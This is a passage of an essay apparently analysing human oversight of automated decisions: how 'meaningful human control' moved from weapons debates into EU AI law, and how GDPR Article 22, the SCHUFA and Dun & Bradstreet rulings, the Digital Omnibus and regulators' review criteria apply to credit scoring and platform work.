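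"In command" sounds the most military of the three terms, but its civilian origin is the best documented. It comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion that the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, adopted on 31 May 2017. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the committee's workers' group, drafted it. In a committee press release, Muller called for people to be in command of "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", and gave jobs, care and medical decisions as examples. The guidelines define the term in much the same way. According to EU Reporter, Muller welcomed the plan to create the expert group because it took up requests the committee had made nine months earlier. Muller later joined the group. The committee knew about autonomous weapons, since warfare was among its areas of concern, but Muller was talking mainly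 about civilian life.

The experts cited a legal source only for a related right, which appeared in the same chapter as the loop terms. They said that people should not be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and cited Article 22 of the GDPR. The guidelines therefore combined a right from data protection law with terms that weapons experts also used.

### From the White Paper to the AI Act

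The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out options for legislation but explicitly excluded military AI. Its passage on human oversight opens with a sentence taken almost word for word from the expert group's guidelines, and then replaces terms such as "human in the loop" with four examples. An office might let only a person refuse a claim for social security benefits. A bank might let software refuse a credit card application if a person could review the refusal afterwards. A driverless car might have a stop button, or its designers might make it stop by itself when visibility is poor.

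These examples are clearer than the guidelines' definitions because each one specifies when a person acts. The benefits claimant gets a human decision before losing anything, while the credit applicant's refusal stands until someone reviews it. Both are the kind of decision that data protection law had regulated for decades, and the Commission added that oversight would not affect people's rights under the GDPR. It also wanted the "appropriate" degree of oversight to vary with the use. The only connection between this text and the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is the word "appropriate", which regulators use whenever they want to allow for differences.

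In January 2021 the European Parliament covered civilian and military AI in a single resolution. Members demanded meaningful human control of AI in defence and warned that AI in health care and the courts should not replace human contact. Parliament later amended the AI Act, so some of the people who shaped it had already considered both subjects together. The resolution could therefore have influenced the Act, but it was not binding, and the Commission had a more direct source for its own draft.

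The Commission proposed the Act that April and explained that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. In Article 14 of the proposal, the Commission required that people be able to oversee such systems effectively and warned against automation bias. It had raised a similar worry in its 1992 data protection memorandum, so the concern need not have come from the Patriot shootdowns.

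The guidelines remained the main reference as the text changed. In June 2023 Parliament proposed principles for all AI systems, including "human agency and oversight", the guidelines' name for their first requirement. In the final Act of 2024, this principle appears only in the non-binding preamble, which also cites the guidelines. Article 14 does not contain the words "meaningful human control". It ties the strength of oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The experts' 2018 draft had already called for stricter governance of more autonomous systems.

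The expert group expressly cited the ethics group, and the Act expressly cites the expert group. These citations carry over a set of ethical principles and a general requirement of oversight, but not the weapons standard. The connection with weapons policy grew weaker as the texts came closer to binding law. The ethics group named the standard and its origin, the experts used it for weapons in their draft and then removed it, and the legislators left it out of Article 14.

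### Texts beyond the European Union

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. They agreed that people may hand control to AI systems in limited contexts, but that responsibility must stay with people or existing legal entities. They said that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI. They also called for "final human determination" where a decision may be irreversible or hard to reverse.

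Campaigners against autonomous weapons had also long talked about life and death decisions. But the phrase applies equally to decisions in a hospital short of ventilators, and UNESCO's member states were writing during a pandemic, so the connection is shared wording at most. UNESCO's test of whether a decision can be reversed could be useful in civilian law. A bank can usually correct a wrong loan refusal, but a family evicted after a wrong decision on housing benefit may never get its home back.

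The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights went further in a 2021 resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022) quotes the commission's concern about autonomous systems "not under meaningful human control". The commission asked states to keep all AI technologies with far-reaching consequences for people under such control, and it wanted human rights law to adopt this as a principle. "Meaningful human control" is a far more distinctive phrase than "appropriate" or "in the loop", so the commission probably borrowed it from the weapons debate. The resolution extends the weapons formula to civilian AI more fully than any of the other texts, but the commission did not specify how much control would be enough for a decision about a loan or a benefit.

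### Civilian rules in the campaign for a weapons treaty

Campaigners have also applied arguments from civilian AI policy to weapons. For a 2022 report, researchers at Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, identified forty states with published policies on domestic AI. They compared these policies with governments' statements about these weapons at the UN. Many governments, the EU's expert group and UNESCO had warned of bias, opaque software and unclear responsibility in civilian AI. The researchers argued that these warnings validated the same concerns about weapons.

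The comparison between weapons and civilian decisions works best as an argument about consistency. If a government thinks a machine should not refuse somebody a loan without human involvement, it should be able to explain why a machine may choose whom to shoot. The government might answer that a missile defence cannot wait for a person, or that the laws of war already set the standard. Those answers have some force for defence against incoming rockets, where the targets are objects and delay can kill people, but much less for weapons that select people as targets.

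The campaign's researchers also pointed out that civilian oversight is hard to apply in war. Under Article 22, the person affected has to learn of the decision, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The target of an air strike cannot do any of this. Armed forces keep the data secret, and no data protection authority inspects the control room. Civilian law also relies heavily on review afterwards, which allows a bank to approve an application it wrongly refused. When a person has been killed, review can at best lead to compensation or punishment. Of the Commission's examples in the White Paper, only approval in advance, a working stop control and limits built into the system make sense for a lethal weapon.

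*Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), by the anti-surveillance group Privacy International, uses civilian law mainly to show where protection stops. It lists the exclusions for defence or national security in the GDPR, the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. It argues that armed forces need huge amounts of personal data, including data from social media, to build and run autonomous weapons, and that they process this data in a "regulatory vacuum". "Vacuum" is too strong, since the GDPR still binds a company that collects data for its own business, and human rights law continues to apply in war. But because of the exclusions, a person has stronger rights against a credit score than against a military target list made partly from the same data.

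The organisation also warned that police and border forces tend to adopt technology that armies developed first. It wants the debate on autonomous weapons to cover police and border uses. If states agreed, the weapons rules would apply to an area that civilian law also regulates.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, likewise calls for a treaty that covers policing as well as war. The report rests mainly on general human rights law, such as the rights to life, privacy and a remedy, so it is weaker evidence of influence from the civilian rules on automated decisions. For Human Rights Watch, meaningful human control requires that operators understand the system, that the technology be reliable and let them intervene, and that its use stay within limits of place, time and type of target. Civilian rules on oversight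 also require understanding and the ability to intervene, but they rarely limit where and when a system can be used. A lender, for example, can run its scoring software across a whole country, day and night.

### A principle for all AI

By late 2026 some governments were calling for human control of AI without tying it to any particular use. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that states should agree on one core principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and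 the public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends.

Muller had asked for nearly the same thing in 2017, when the European committee called for people to retain control over machines "at all times". But Burnham had a different danger in mind, because the government feared that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction. Its announcement did not mention weapons, although the UN conference on autonomous weapons had ended earlier that month. The similarity to meaningful human control therefore does not show that the government took the idea from the weapons debate.

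A principle this broad also does not govern most individual decisions. A bank could leave every loan refusal to software and still comply, provided that people could notice faults in the software and step in. An applicant who was wrongly refused would have a right to a review only if another law granted one. Even the general control that Burnham asked for may not be achievable. In a warning published the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

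## How the GDPR limits decisions made solely by machines

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Paragraph 2 exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under paragraph 3, an organisation that relies on the contract or consent exemption must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, in any of these exempt decisions.

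If a bank wants software to refuse loans, Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. If all three conditions are met, the bank must qualify for an exception and have safeguards in place.

Suppose that Marta, a self-employed plumber, asks a bank for €12,000 to replace her van. She earns enough to repay it, but she missed two payments on an earlier loan while she was in hospital. The bank might handle her application in one of three ways:

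- The bank's own software refuses her within a minute and sends the email.
- A credit agency gives Marta a score of 38 out of 100. The bank turns down almost everyone below 50, and an employee signs the letter.
- The bank's own software recommends refusal and a clerk approves it, as the clerk does with every refusal the software recommends.

### When a score is a decision

The bank's refusal is plainly a decision, but the agency's score is harder to classify because the agency neither lends money nor refuses loans. In the 2014 case about the credit bureau SCHUFA, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a score as mere preparation for the lender's decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The GDPR had applied for more than five years, but this was the CJEU's first chance to interpret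 Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The applicant, whom the Court called OQ, was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender a negative assessment. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

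The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU noted that the preamble includes a "measure" in the term, and it read "decision" broadly enough to cover a calculated probability that somebody will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA had produced the score by profiling. To assess the score's effects, the Court relied on the German judges' finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. It ruled that an agency makes an automated decision when it creates a score on which a third party "draws strongly" in entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person scored.

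The Court's main concern was a gap in protection. If calculating scores were only a preparatory step, the agency would owe applicants nothing under Article 22 because it had decided nothing. The lender would owe them an explanation but could not give one, since it does not know how the agency calculates them. By treating the score as a decision, the Court put the duty on the organisation that has the information. Ruth Boardman of the law firm Bird & Bird concluded in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the obligation to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency and not just on the lender.

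The agency therefore made an automated decision about Marta when it calculated her score of 38. The judgment also partly restores the European Parliament's failed proposal to cover decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing. The Court's test, "draws strongly", is close to "predominantly", but the Court applied it only to scores that one organisation sends to another.

The phrase is also about as vague. The Court set no percentage, and the share of low scorers whom a bank refuses would be a poor guide, because a careful loan officer might refuse nearly all of them when most really are bad risks. It would be more informative to count how many people like Marta, who have a low score but good evidence in their favour, the bank accepts. If it accepts none of them, the score is determining the outcome.

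### Solely automated, with significant effects

When the bank's software refuses Marta without human involvement, the refusal is solely automated. The agency's score is also solely automated, even though an employee signs the bank's letter, because the CJEU looked for human involvement where the score was produced.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that issued the first guidelines on Article 22 in 2017. The group wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and not "a token review". If the clerk approves every refusal without opening the file, the decision is still solely automated. Article 22 no longer applies if the clerk reads about the hospital stay and considers whether it matters, even if the clerk still refuses.

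A lawyer for Marta might argue that the software's recommendation is itself a decision, since the clerk draws strongly on it. That would stretch the SCHUFA ruling, which concerned a score sent to a third party. The gap in protection that concerned the Court is also smaller here, because the bank runs the software and can explain it. But if the argument failed, a bank that had been buying scores could escape the ruling by building its own scoring software and hiring a clerk. The Court expressly wanted to prevent organisations from circumventing Article 22, so the argument has some chance.

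The third question is easy to answer for all three versions. A decision has legal effects if it changes somebody's rights or contracts, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit. The preamble gives two examples of "similarly" significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without human intervention. Rijo, who writes for the advertising trade, notes that most targeted advertising falls below this level. A slightly higher interest rate or a lower credit card limit is a borderline case.

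The rule also covers decisions with good effects. If the software grants Marta the loan, that creates a contract, which is a legal effect, so the bank needs an exception for that decision too.

### The three exceptions

Banks would normally want to use the contract exception, which allows a solely automated decision that is "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract. A bank clearly needs to check whether Marta can repay a loan, but it is much less clear that software has to do it alone. The Working Party read "necessary" narrowly, so that an automated decision does not qualify if the organisation could reach the same goal by another effective method that intrudes less on privacy. It accepted, however, that a very large number of applications might make routine human involvement impractical.

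A lender that receives 2,000 applications a day and allows ten minutes for each would need about 42 clerks working eight hours. This would be expensive but possible, and the authorities did not specify how much expense an organisation must accept before automation becomes necessary. The CJEU has interpreted "necessary" strictly elsewhere in the GDPR. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that a company can rely on a contract to justify processing personal data only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the contract and no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. If judges apply that test to Article 22, a bank with enough clerks will struggle to meet it. The bank could fairly reply that a clerk who reads Marta's bank statements intrudes on her privacy more than software does, though rejected applicants may disagree.

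Explicit consent is almost as hard to rely on. Under the GDPR, people must be able to refuse consent without suffering for it, and someone who will get no loan unless they tick the box cannot really refuse. A bank would have to offer an alternative, such as a decision by a clerk on the same terms. If it can offer this to everybody, it has less need for the exception.

The remaining exception covers decisions authorised by EU or national law, if that law also contains suitable safeguards. The legislators mentioned fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as an example in the preamble. Germany had a provision on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it met the GDPR's conditions, and the CJEU left that question to the German court. As MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains, the German judges also had to establish whether the score had determined the refusal in OQ's case and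 whether SCHUFA complied with the other requirements. The German government proposed a new provision on scoring in February 2024, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early.

The agency is in a weaker position than the bank because it has no contract with Marta and usually has no opportunity to ask for her consent. It could argue that the bank's contract is enough, since the contract exception refers to a contract between the person and "a" data controller, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. But it would still have to show that its automated score was necessary for that contract, which is hard if the bank could assess her in some other way. A credit agency's legal position therefore depends heavily on whether its country has passed a valid law allowing such scores.

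### The safeguards and who receives them

If the bank relies on a contract or on consent, Marta can demand that a person review her case. She can also explain the hospital stay and contest the refusal. If the bank relies on a law that authorises the automated decision, that law must provide safeguards, which may differ from these three rights.

All of this happens after the refusal, and only if Marta asks. The bank then has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex, and the seller of the van may not wait that long. The reviewer has to consider her objections but does not have to accept them, and the GDPR does not oblige the bank to lend.

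| Question | Software refuses alone | Agency's score settles the answer | Clerk approves each refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Yes, the refusal | Yes, the score itself | Yes, the refusal |
| Is it solely automated? | Yes | Yes, at the agency | Only if the approval is a formality |
| Are the effects significant? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does an exception apply? | Contract, if automation is necessary; consent, if Marta can freely refuse it | Doubtful without a valid law | The bank needs one only if the approval is a formality |
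| What can Marta demand? | Human intervention, a chance to state her view and a chance to contest | The same from the agency, or whatever the authorising law provides | Nothing under Article 22 if the clerk really considered her case |

If the software refuses Marta without any clerk, Article 22 gives her the right to a human review and to contest the result. Oddly, she gets neither if the clerk reads the whole file and refuses her because the software is usually right. She keeps the GDPR's general rights, such as seeing her data and correcting errors, but these help little when the data are accurate and the judgement is bad.

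### What the agency has to explain

People cannot easily contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require organisations to tell people about automated decisions covered by Article 22 and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about what this meant. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of an individual decision, because the legislators had mentioned one only in the preamble, which is not binding.

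The CJEU settled much of this dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet produced a poor result. An Austrian court found that the credit agency had not given the customer meaningful information. The agency then disclosed some information, but it wrongly suggested that the customer's credit was good. When the customer tried to enforce the judgment, the authorities in Vienna considered that the agency had done enough. The customer went back to court, and a Viennese judge asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose and whether it could withhold trade secrets.

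The Court read the duty to inform together with the safeguards in Article 22. People need to understand a decision to state their view and contest it, so they have a right to an explanation of how the system reached its result in their case. As Rijo summarises the ruling, the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The Court suggested that it might help to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

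In Marta's case, the agency might tell her that the two missed payments lowered her score by 20 points and that she would otherwise have scored 58, above the bank's threshold. She could then send the bank her hospital records. This explanation would be much more useful to her than the formula, but it would show only what changes the score, not whether people who miss payments because of illness are really worse risks. To challenge the assumption that they are, she would need figures on how such borrowers repay, and the judgment does not clearly entitle her to them.

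The Court sought a compromise on trade secrets. An agency that considers some of the information secret has to show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the agency's interest against the applicant's. A national law may not exclude access to trade secrets in every case, as an Austrian provision did. The agency therefore doesn't make the final decision on secrecy, but it may take an applicant years to reach that stage, as it did for the phone customer, who had obtained a first judgment in 2019.

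The ruling has begun to have effects. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied it on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on a draft about the right to an explanation, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

Because the score counts as a decision under SCHUFA, the agency owes the kind of explanation that the Court described in Dun & Bradstreet. If a refusal falls outside Article 22 because a clerk exercised real judgement, Marta's claim to the same explanation becomes much weaker, although the software's recommendation may have mattered just as much.

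### A prohibition or a right to invoke

The opening words of Article 22 can be read in two ways. They either forbid solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, or give people a right to object, in which case an organisation may go on automating decisions until somebody objects. The earlier directive had left this choice to national governments.

The wording favours reading Article 22 as a right to object rather than a prohibition. The article uses the word "right" and stands in the chapter that also contains the rights to see, correct and erase data, most of which people have to exercise themselves. Elsewhere in the GDPR, legislators wrote explicit prohibitions when they wanted them, for instance on the use of health data. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended this reading in 2021.

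The exceptions in Article 22 suggest that it prohibits solely automated decisions by default, rather than merely giving people a right to object. If a bank could decide by machine until a customer objected, it would have no reason to obtain her explicit consent. The Article 29 Working Party had already read the article as a prohibition in 2017. A right to object would also be of little practical use, because few people know that software has decided about them, and those who find out have usually lost the loan or the job by then.

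In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU agreed with the Working Party, describing Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle" that people do not have to invoke individually. The German judges had not asked about this, and the Court addressed it in only one sentence. But it used the point later in the judgment, when it warned that SCHUFA would breach the prohibition if the German provision turned out to be invalid.

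A right to object would let the bank refuse thousands of applicants by software and provide a clerk only for the few who complained, whereas a prohibition requires it to have a valid exception before it refuses anyone this way. A data protection authority can also act against the whole practice, even if Marta never complains.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the CNIL, the French authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, calls the fine the second-largest so far under the GDPR. Uber said that it would appeal and that its policies include human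 reviews. If human reviewers really made the decisions to suspend drivers, those decisions were not solely automated and Article 22 did not apply to them.

Drivers complained through an organisation with the resources to pursue the matter for six years, so the case does not prove that the prohibition works without complaints. It does show that a bank that automates its refusals without a valid exception now risks a larger financial loss, as well as having to reconsider a few applications.

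### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws meant to reduce costs for business. The proposal would replace the right at the start of the article with a sentence saying that organisations "may" take solely automated decisions, but only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. It would also specify that the contract exception is available even if the organisation could have reached the decision another way.

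AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper by the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. This is only partly right, because "you may do this only if" and "you may not do this unless" allow the same things. The Commission's wording would also have settled whether people must object before the protection applies. But courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might have read a list of permissions more broadly. People would also have found it harder to see that the article gives them a right.

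The second change matters more. At present, Marta can argue that the bank did not need to leave her application to software because a clerk could have assessed it. The Commission would have removed this argument. A bank could have automated every refusal even if it received only thirty applications a day and had a clerk free to assess them. The safeguards in the third paragraph would have remained, so Marta could still have demanded human intervention afterwards.

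The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. The EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on it on 11 February 2026. Nine days later Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a first compromise, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, and welcomed this.

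The Commission's idea survived in recital 38, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. In the draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the recital again begins with a person's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, a change reported in Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. But a later sentence still allows an organisation to automate a decision even though a human could also take it. The presidency's marked changes to the Commission's wording include a new opening for this sentence, which would have been pointless if the presidency had meant to delete the rest.

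The sentence was still in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) on 22 June. Earlier that month, the presidency had sent governments the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a long list of ways its text would simplify the GDPR. The list did not include automated decisions. The governments therefore seem to have wanted to keep the structure of Article 22 and loosen the contract exception through the recital.

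A recital is not binding, and the CJEU does not allow one to override an article. But judges use recitals to interpret unclear words, and "necessary" is unclear. With the new recital, a bank could say that the legislators had considered the argument about the clerk and rejected it. Marta could answer that they had kept "necessary" in the article, and that the word means little if it makes no difference whether a human could do the job. Under the recital, an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one, but that comparison does not include the clerk.

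Governments needed four more months to agree, for reasons that had little to do with Article 22. Ireland took over the chair in July. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes a failed attempt on 7 October and further talks about trade secrets, which mattered to Germany. The governments' ambassadors approved a 179-page text on 21 October. The sentence on human decisions probably remained in it, since the last disputes were about other subjects. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

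Negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, so the final wording is not settled. Until the new wording takes effect, banks have to work with the present article, which does not explain what "necessary" means.

A looser contract exception would have some benefits for people like Marta. A bank whose clerks approve refusals only as a formality could lawfully leave them to software, and its applicants would gain the right to an explanation and to contest the result. Applicants at banks whose clerks really do judge would be worse off. A person would no longer decide their applications, and at best one would review a refusal afterwards, if the applicants knew to ask.

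## How much human involvement is enough

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a review counts as human involvement if a clerk weighs each file, but not if the clerk approves the software's refusals without reading the files. Most reviewers are somewhere in between. They read some files and skim others, or are allowed to overrule the software but seldom do. The GDPR sets no threshold, so regulators and a few courts have had to work one out.

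In September 2014, before the GDPR was adopted, France's Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court and an adviser to the government, proposed confirming that human intervention in a decision must be real and not merely formal. The next month, a member of parliament asked the government what it intended to do. The reply, printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 67500*, came in December 2016. The government had chosen transparency instead, with a new law that required public bodies to publish the rules of their main algorithms and tell people when an algorithm had contributed to a decision about them. A benefits claimant could then find out that software had assessed the claim, but not whether the official who signed the letter had read the claim.

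### What regulators look for

The Article 29 Working Party set out the basic criteria in its 2017 guidelines, revised in February 2018. It ruled out token reviews and wrote that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. National authorities have since explained these criteria in more detail and added two: that the reviewer has enough time, and that there is evidence the review makes a difference.

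The authority to change a decision has to exist in practice as well as in the job description. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to change anything in the system. Fear can also keep people from correcting a system. A trainer warned staff at Polish job centres not to correct a profiling system because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The staff rarely corrected it.

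A competent reviewer could make the decision without the software and knows roughly how the software works and how often it is wrong. Perhaps few people have both kinds of knowledge, particularly in medicine, so the Dutch authority suggests that specialists in the subject could review cases together with specialists in the algorithm.

The criterion of relevant data matters because a reviewer who has only the data the software used will struggle to correct its assessment. In one of the Dutch examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. The authority warns that if reviewers cannot consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated.

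The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends presuming that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should then arrange oversight as if the system were deciding alone. Unlike Article 22, this presumption would cover the loan officer who thinks about each case but trusts the score too much. But the EDPS expressly states that it is not offering a legal interpretation, so a refused applicant could not rely on the presumption in court.

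The other papers are similarly cautious. The Dutch authority wrote that its draft was not a checklist, and the EDPS did not design its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) for formally assessing compliance. Respondents to the Dutch draft wanted clearer definitions, and several asked what legal status it had, according to the authority's summary of the replies, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). In the final version of July 2025, the authority called for manageable workloads, real authority and monitoring of override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The civilian standard is therefore much better described than "meaningful human control" of weapons, but an organisation still cannot tell from it whether it has done enough.

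### Workload

Time is the easiest criterion to measure, and too little of it can make the others worthless. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), describes a hypothetical reviewer who has to check 100 100-page reports a day, which means reading 21 pages a minute.

A less extreme office can have the same problem simply because its caseload grows. Suppose software at a benefits office proposes suspending payments, and two reviewers, each working 140 hours a month, check the proposals. If the software makes 4,000 proposals a month, the reviewers have 4.2 minutes for each. If it makes 40,000, they have about 25 seconds, only slightly more than the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer described spending on each target from Lavender.

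The average also hides the difficult cases. If one case in ten needs 20 minutes because the reviewer has to read a letter or telephone the claimant, these cases take 8,000 minutes in the smaller workload, leaving about 2.4 minutes for each of the others. In the larger workload they would take 80,000 minutes, almost five times the time the reviewers have.

The reviewers' authority, training and access to the files are the same in both versions, so an auditor who read only the office's procedures would not notice the change. But at 25 seconds a case, the reviewers cannot read most of the data and will rarely find a reason to use their authority. To keep the original 4.2 minutes a case, the office would need 20 reviewers, which might cancel much of the saving it bought the software to achieve.

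No regulator has set a minimum time for a review. The Dutch authority reasonably thinks there is no ideal figure, because so much depends on the decision. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. In its checklist, it asks institutions to set a maximum workload for each shift and to keep reviewers free of other tasks during reviews. But the institution chooses the maximum. An office could meet the workload request by allowing 1,000 cases in a seven-hour shift, which would give reviewers about 25 seconds a case.

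### Drivers and couriers

Two Amsterdam courts reached opposite conclusions about the same reviewers at Uber. The company had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud, and the drivers lost the income they had earned through its app. Nobody from Uber spoke to them or heard their side, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal ruling. Uber told them the decision was final, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati.

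Uber told the district court that its software only detected signs of possible fraud. It said that a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and that two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. The law firm De Clercq reports that in March 2021 the court accepted, based on this explanation, that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

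The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Uber maintained that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but the judges found that the company had not shown these investigations to be much more than symbolic. They had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to keep their accounts open or close them.

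The courts differed mainly over proof. The district court accepted Uber's description of its procedure, while the appeal court asked what difference the procedure had made. The appeal court's approach seems better, because Uber had the records and a driver in London could not find out what happened in an office in Kraków. It also helps address nominal approval, since an organisation can no longer rely on a procedure that has little effect in practice.

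A conversation is an imperfect test, though. A reviewer might clear a driver by checking location records without calling anyone, and a call can be a formality. But a driver often knows things that aren't in the records, such as why a trip took a strange route.

Uber's rule that two employees must agree did not persuade the appeal court that there was enough human involvement. The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for serious decisions, but wants the two reviewers to judge independently. If both start from the same fraud warning and the second knows what the first decided, the second review adds little to the first.

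In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The appeal court decided two related cases on the same day, one against Uber and one against its competitor Ola. In 2021, the district court had found that Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classed as invalid, with no human involvement beforehand. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said that to his knowledge this was the first time a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22 (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). Across the three appeals, the judges also treated ride allocation, price calculation, drivers' ratings and "fraud probability scores" as automated decisions, according to *Between Humans and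 Machines* (Biber, 2024).

Unlike account closures, ride allocations happen within seconds, so a ride-hailing app could not operate if a person had to consider each one. Under Article 22, a decision does not count as human merely because people supervise the system, as armed forces do with rocket defences. A platform that relies on an exception instead usually has to offer a review afterwards.

In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, a food-delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million. Foodinho's software scored couriers and let those with high scores book shifts first, so a low score meant less work. In July the authority fined Deliveroo's Italian subsidiary €2.5 million over similar practices. In both cases it found that couriers lacked the safeguards required by Article 22 of the GDPR, including a way to obtain human intervention and contest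 the result.

The Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million in November 2024. It had opened the investigation after a courier died in a road accident while making a delivery and the company then sent a standard message closing the courier's account. A reviewer with little training or time could have stopped that message.

The Garante found that Foodinho lacked a safeguard, which is fairly easy to establish. Uber did have human reviewers, so the judges in Amsterdam had to decide whether the reviewers' work counted as human involvement.

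### What an override rate shows

Organisations that want to prove their reviewers matter will probably begin by counting overrides, the cases in which a reviewer rejects the software's result. The Dutch authority calls this a simple method and a starting point for further investigation. More investigation is needed because a low count can mean either that reviewers never look at the results or that the results need no correction.

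The following figures are invented. Two offices use software that proposes refusing applications, and reviewers in both overturn 1 percent of the proposals:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals the software proposes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Proposals that are wrong | 120 | 1,000 |
| Wrong proposals that reviewers overturn | 90 | 60 |
| Correct proposals that reviewers overturn | 10 | 40 |
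| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong refusals that applicants receive | 30 | 940 |

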